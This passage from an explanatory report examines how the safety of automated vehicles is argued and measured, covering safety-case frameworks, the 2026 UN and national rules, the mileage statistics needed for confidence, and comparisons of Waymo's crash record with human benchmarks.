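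To find the situations, Yu and colleagues extended the car industry's usual hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, with a list of "safe events" that should follow from safe instructions. They tried this on SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator. Their work outlines a safety argument more than it shows that SimLingo is safe. Their published procedure searches the system's documents for evidence for each of the most detailed claims but has no explicit step for finding evidence against them.

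The model's written explanations seem to be weak evidence that the vehicle is safe. Yu and colleagues think explanations help passengers understand what the car is doing and feel safer, but passengers can feel safe in a dangerous car. In tests by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo's explanations were also a poor guide to its planned driving.

A stated reason can support a claim about driving only if developers have shown that the reason and the driving change together. They could test this by altering the scene, as Cercola and colleagues did, and measuring both. Yu and colleagues leave explainability to future work.

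Lee and colleagues say a safety case can use "mechanistic" evidence, meaning findings about a network's inner workings, but they note that nobody can yet interpret the mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms. The SMIRK safety case relies on tests instead, and its networks produce outputs without explanations.

For now, interpretability is probably more useful for finding defeaters than for supporting claims. If engineers discover that a detector relies on the pavement beneath a pedestrian's feet, they have a good reason to doubt that it will detect people in the road. Finding no such weakness is only weak evidence that the detector is sound, because their tools may have missed one.

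Developers can also build the argument around the vehicle's behaviour, which is how Nolte and colleagues (2025) approach AI-based driving. This suits an end-to-end model, because developers can test whether the car leaves enough room for a cyclist without inspecting any intermediate output. A claim about behaviour still needs evidence from the conditions the car will meet.

### Judging how much confidence is justified

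A safety case can be well organised and still be unconvincing. Assurance 2.0, a framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, is meant to make weak reasoning easier to find. It requires developers to look actively for defeaters, and either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. It also restricts arguments to five kinds of step, which Chen and colleagues list. Applied to the hospital shuttle, they might look like this:

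| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a claim more specific | Replace "safe for people in its path" with "stops before reaching anyone in its path" |
| Substitute one claim for another | Replace a claim about the hospital grounds with one about the test track |
| Divide a claim | Separate stopping in time into detecting the person and braking |
| Calculate | Derive a stopping distance of 9.4 metres from the speed, response time and braking |
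| Bring in evidence | Use the brake tests to support the figure of 4 m/s² |

A "side claim" justifies a step in the argument. The substitution in the table needs a side claim that the test track resembles the hospital grounds closely enough. Writing it down is useful because a reviewer might otherwise accept the test results without noticing that the track has no parked ambulances.

The ideal in Assurance 2.0 is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. It is hard to see how anyone could fully achieve this for a car on public streets, where new information arrives every day.

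Some engineers try to express confidence as a number. Suppose the top claim follows if n smaller claims are all true, and dᵢ is the probability that claim i is false. Then:

probability that the top claim holds ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

This is true whether or not the claims are independent. With ten claims and a 2% doubt about each, the developers can be at least 80% confident in the top claim. To reach 99%, they would have to reduce the average doubt to 0.1%. Because the doubts add up, a case with 200 claims needs extremely strong support for each one.

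The difficulty is finding the value of each d. Brake tests can provide a reasonable estimate for the braking claim, but there is no similar test for the claim that the developers have thought of every important hazard, so its d comes from somebody's judgement. The final figure can look much more precise than that judgement justifies.

Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for doubt in the stated context, the evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claim. For the shuttle, people might use the loop after dark, the 3,000 approaches might include the same few people many times, or detecting someone might not lead the shuttle to brake. These doubts need different remedies, and more test approaches would not resolve the last one. Burton and Herd conclude that developers need qualitative arguments as well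 as measurements, and must keep refining the assurance case after release.

Chen and colleagues, who include an author from the British self-driving company Wayve, consider measuring confidence one of the weaknesses of Assurance 2.0. They also want a more systematic way to find missing arguments. Their framework divides a vehicle's life into requirements, testing and the period after release, and covers each phase under six headings from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and the environment.

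These headings are a sensible checklist, but they can't guarantee completeness. An engineer who reads "Environment" may consider rain but not a patient who has fallen in the road.

### Whether safety cases make anything safer

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that companies may write them to defend decisions they have already made. Chen and colleagues report that engineers sometimes use Goal Structuring Notation, the usual way to diagram a safety case, only for documenting past decisions. The notation makes it easy to see how the claims fit together, but not whether the evidence is good.

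The standard example of a failed safety case comes from aviation. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was less than two years old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated preparing the case as a paperwork exercise and missed the dangers that probably caused the fire.

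Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports this conclusion. She recommended that they try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence on whether safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

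Searching for defeaters directly addresses the first point. Independent assessment also helps, provided the assessor can stop a release. So does starting the case early, because a defeater found during design is much easier to fix than one found a week before launch. These measures don't remove the bias completely, because the company chooses which defeaters to write down and the people looking for them may want the release to go ahead.

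The lack of evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is harder to answer. Serious accidents are rare, and companies that write good safety cases probably do other things well too, so a simple comparison between companies would not isolate the effect of the cases. Supporters can reply that somebody has to judge whether the evidence for a vehicle's safety is sufficient anyway, and that a written argument makes this judgement easier to challenge. That is a good reason to require a safety case, but it doesn't show that requiring one will prevent crashes.

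Chen and colleagues note that critics also consider traditional assurance expensive and say it slows innovation. SMIRK needed a two-year project for one braking function on an empty simulated road. A city robotaxi has many more functions, and its developers have to revisit the argument with each software update. Automated tools could track which claims an update affects, but a person still has to decide whether the old evidence applies.

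### The UN rules

Regulators are now making safety cases compulsory. The UN rules of 24 June 2026 consist of two nearly identical texts under separate international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the older agreement, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The other text is a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which do not belong to the older agreement.

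ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that both texts require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, credible tests, a safety case and continuous monitoring after release. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the safety management system must pass an audit and cover the vehicle's full life cycle. Virtual tests must meet credibility criteria, and vehicles must record safety-relevant data. The manufacturer must use simulation, test tracks and real roads to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

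The rules contain relatively few fixed tests. In a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but leaves much to the reviewer's judgment.

The required level of safety is also open to interpretation. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would count as better than another. One company could compare its vehicle with a mathematical model of an attentive driver, and another could use crash data.

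Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that, under the drafts, a national approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, depending on the country. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the older agreement accept each other's approvals without further checks. A weak review in one country could therefore put a vehicle with a poorly supported safety case on the roads of many others.

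Reports differ on when the rules will enter into force. The UN announcement reproduced by ERTICO gave about one month, while François Guichard, secretary of the responsible working party, told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by the international motoring federation FIA, the FIA's Stefano Ammirati welcomes the rules but cautions that they are the beginning of a changing framework and do not definitively validate the technology.

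### China and the United States

China is adding its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. By 26 June 2026 the drafters had finished and the standard was going through approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site China.org.cn. The standard sets minimum safety requirements for different levels of automation and introduces standard test scenarios. It also strengthens user training and information to discourage misuse and excessive trust.

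In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative says the national rules are based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Standard scenarios should make it easier to compare manufacturers, but developers can tune vehicles to them, so the wider safety case still matters.

The United States voted for the global technical regulation, but the vote did not make it American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin a national process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and can give notice if it decides it cannot adopt it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so normally no authority reviews a safety case before a car goes on sale. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, told NHTSA that several concepts in the draft were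 too vague and that any safety-case requirements must be compatible with the American system.

NHTSA is also in the early stages of planning its own performance requirements, in line with its preference for objective tests. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), scheduled for publication on 31 July, reports only that the agency has announced the start of this work.

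A company whose vehicle does not meet existing federal standards, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, can apply for an exemption. NHTSA used to set the conditions once for the vehicle's whole life. It now plans to begin by permitting what the system can already do, then change the terms as the system develops or safety problems appear. A company might start with a small, low-speed service and later ask to expand it. NHTSA would then have to decide whether evidence from the original streets justifies driving on new ones.

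## What road mileage and crash records can show

A company that wants to expand its driverless service to new streets will probably cite the miles its cars have already driven. Real roads include things that developers may have forgotten to put in simulations and test tracks, such as wheelchair users and parked ambulances. But fatal crashes are rare, so it takes a great many miles to show that driverless cars have fewer of them than human drivers do.

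### Miles without a death

The calculation is the same as for the detector with no misses in 3,000 test approaches. If r is the chance of a death in any one mile, setting the chance of no deaths in n miles, (1 − r)ⁿ, to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is below r:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

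The required mileage changes with the death rate from human driving. At the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, 173 million miles would have been enough. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate since 2014 between about 1.1 and 1.4, with no sign of improvement.

If the cars have one fatal crash along the way, they need to drive further. The relevant chance is now that of having at most one death in n miles:

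e^(−rn) × (1 + rn) = 0.05

This holds when rn is about 4.74, which gives 435 million miles. After two deaths, the figure is 578 million.

Driving these distances would only show that the cars are no worse than people. A company would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a car with a 20% lower death rate is safer than human drivers. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries takes 161 million miles. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

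### Using what the company already knows

The figure of 275 million miles leaves out other evidence, such as simulations or proofs about the braking system. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence as a "prior", a probability assigned to each possible death rate before the driving starts. However, few people could justify all of these probabilities, and when the driving record contains no deaths, the choice of prior largely determines the answer.

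Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, takes a partial belief and finds the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining probability sits just above the human death rate, where a clean record does least to rule it out. The distance needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is then:

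n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (r − g)

Here r is the human death rate, g is one hundredth of it, and 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who starts with 10% needs 476 million.

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no driving, so the conclusion depends on whether that confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple, separately verified safety systems could justify it. That seems optimistic for a car that depends on perception, because a verified emergency brake doesn't help if the detector misses the pedestrian.

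A death also greatly increases the mileage the method requires, from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion with 90% initial confidence. The assessor's prior belief allows for an almost perfect car, which would almost never kill anyone, so in the worst case one death removes nearly all the support that the prior provided.

### Waymo's record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the company drove most of these miles while running a public service, so passengers and pedestrians took the risk before the evidence was available.

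Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals treat the human rate as exact:

| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
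|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The largest difference is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, and nine with cyclists, compared with 65. The proportional difference is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected.

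An earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers, published in a peer-reviewed journal, covered 56.7 million miles. It found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* adds that pedestrian crashes fell by 92%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, did its own study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Federal rules made companies report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, including doubtful cases, and compared them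 with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles driven by humans. Both sets of figures exclude motorways.

| Crashes | Waymo's count | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo hit a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
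| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall rate was 68% lower. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure comes from two crashes. The pedestrian and cyclist results are too uncertain to show a difference.

The two records overlap, since Waymo's 271.3 million miles include the 50 million that the institute studied. Their agreement is good evidence that Waymo's favourable result doesn't depend on the company's own way of counting, but the records are not independent trials of the cars.

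### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in federal reports up to December 2024. In their data, human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

The same rate would give about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had been involved in no more than one, this would show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, but two would fall just short of that confidence level.

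Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. It counts them under "serious injury or worse", so at most three of its crashes in that category can have been fatal. That count excludes any crash for which the company had not obtained a police report.

Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal deaths that only an automated vehicle would cause, because every case was a crash that happened with people driving.

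### How much depends on the human benchmark

Waymo's intervals are narrow because they cover only chance. The choice of benchmark can matter more, as these injury-crash rates per million miles show:

| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
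| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so it multiplies the reported number by about 1.47. This adjustment alone would account for almost all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between places.

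In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as the institute's. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's approach is probably closer to the right comparison, but its result is sensitive to the weighting. Three months earlier, Waymo put the San Francisco benchmark at 7.25. The city also accounts for more than half of all the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts.

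Comparing Waymo's own injury rates with the institute's lower benchmarks is a severe test, and it is biased against Waymo because the company counts every alleged injury, while the benchmarks include only crashes reported to the police. Waymo's rate is still 47% lower in San Francisco and 50% to 63% lower in the other three cities. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but a poor choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain all of it.

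Neither benchmark fully accounts for time of day or weather, because nobody has detailed enough figures for human mileage. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Correcting for darkness might therefore favour Waymo, but correcting for speed might make its record look worse if its cars spend more time on slow streets.

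The benchmarks also include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating the benchmarks is a lower standard than matching the careful and competent driver in British law. Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than people do doesn't by itself make a vehicle safe. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover.

Insurance claims provide a partial answer, because insurers can separate newer cars from older ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features. The recent models are more like Waymo's cars, but some of the people driving them may still have been drunk.

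### Reading the crash reports

The institute's result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate, they would have had about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64. The researchers had only 372 driverless Waymo reports, so they would have had to misjudge well over 100 of them for Waymo's true crash rate to match the human rate.

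Smaller errors are quite possible, because the companies write the reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the written accounts and checked the results against other fields in the same reports. The points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Its classifications tended to follow the company's description of events.

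A tow is also poor evidence of a severe crash, because operators recover any automated vehicle that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes after which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 after which the other party's vehicle did.

Empty cars make injury figures look better, since nobody inside can be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. Jang found an injury in 28% of driverless crashes, 44% of those with somebody in the automated vehicle, and 66% of crashes of human-driven vehicles. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven crashes.

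Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a strong reply. Empty cars also have the benefit of carrying no one who could be hurt, though empty trips add traffic. If Waymo's crash rate is 80% lower, the total number of crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

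### Other operators

Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise vehicles, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately.

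Jang tried to work around the gap by comparing the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. But doubling a fleet's crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged, so these shares can't show whether the fleet is safe.

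For rear-end crashes, Jang used the number of times other vehicles rear-ended a fleet's cars as a substitute for mileage. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were rear-ended (interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Without the dominant operator, the driverless ratio was 0.14, but the interval widened to between 0 and 0.45.

A car that brakes abruptly could get a good ratio because other drivers keep running into it. In the institute's study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind no more often per mile than human drivers' cars, which is reassuring. Nobody can make the same check for the other companies.

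### New software and new cities

Waymo's record combines many software versions. The company correctly replies that recent miles dominate the total, as it drove 50.7 million miles between March and June 2026 alone. It adds that splitting the record would leave too few crashes per version, and that it relies on its safety case to approve new releases.

If an update raised Waymo's injury crash rate by 20% from its current 0.67 per million miles, Kalra and Paddock's method would need about 280 million miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is more than Waymo has ever driven. A disastrous update would show up much sooner, but a moderately harmful one could go undetected until several later versions had replaced it.

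A December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, compares the problem to approving an airliner. Most large airliners turn out to have low accident rates, but regulators have to decide in advance whether a new type will be an exception.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence an old driving record provides about a new version of a car or a new city. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe in city B, it needs no more driving there. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the car needs about 19 million further miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in city A, because doubt about whether the cities are similar has removed most of the assessor's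 original confidence.

An early crash record from one city reveals little. In Austin, the institute's study included two crashes over 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

Waymo's crash record is weaker evidence about driving in snow than about driving in another warm city. Waymo says that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash data nor its benchmark covers those conditions. The comparison also leaves out motorways, where the company has driven relatively little. Quartz (2026) reports a related objection from analysts, that the cars use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

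### Harms outside the count

A car can be dangerous or obstructive without crashing, as when it passes a stopped school bus or blocks an ambulance. If a patient dies because of the delay, no crash database will connect the death to the car. Crash counts also leave out details of the crashes they include. The Cruise crash in San Francisco would appear as one crash with a serious injury, and the total would not show that the car made the injuries worse by dragging the injured woman.

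In response to concerns about cars that stop unexpectedly, Waymo notes that it counts every crash in which somebody hits a stopped Waymo, but it leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its vehicle. If a driver swerves round a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the comparison omits the cyclist's injury. This exclusion has a good statistical reason, because police data also leave out vehicles that nobody touched. But robotaxis may stop in odd places more often than people do, and then leaving out untouched vehicles for both would hide a real difference. Companies could report these crashes separately.

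### Near misses and hard braking

Leading measures are events that might give warning of crashes before enough crashes have happened to count. One common example is time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s will hit it in 2 seconds if neither changes speed. A company might record a near miss whenever this time falls below 1.5 seconds, and a hard-braking event whenever the car slows at more than 4 m/s².

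Counting near misses could reveal a change in safety sooner than counting injury crashes. If near misses were 1,000 times as common, a company could detect a 20% increase in them after about 280,000 miles, compared with 280 million for injury crashes. But near misses are useful for this only if they rise and fall with crashes, and a software update can change that relationship. A car that brakes earlier and harder may have fewer near misses in front but be hit from behind more often.

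More seriously, measures that rely on the car's own perception can miss dangers the car fails to perceive. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe did not brake hard before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, so a count of hard braking would have missed the collision. The figures can even improve when a detector gets worse at finding pedestrians, because the car doesn't brake for people it hasn't detected. Developers can reduce this problem by analysing recorded sensor data with slower, more accurate software.

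Disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over, were for years the most familiar leading measure of safety. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable for safety claims. The number depends partly on how cautious the drivers are and which streets they use, and fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean fewer deaths.

A company that wants to use near misses as evidence of safety should show that cities or software versions with more near misses later had more crashes. Waymo's 183 injury crashes may be enough for a rough test, but its three crashes with serious injury or death are far too few. Outsiders can't run the test because Waymo's safety page has no figures for near misses or hard braking.
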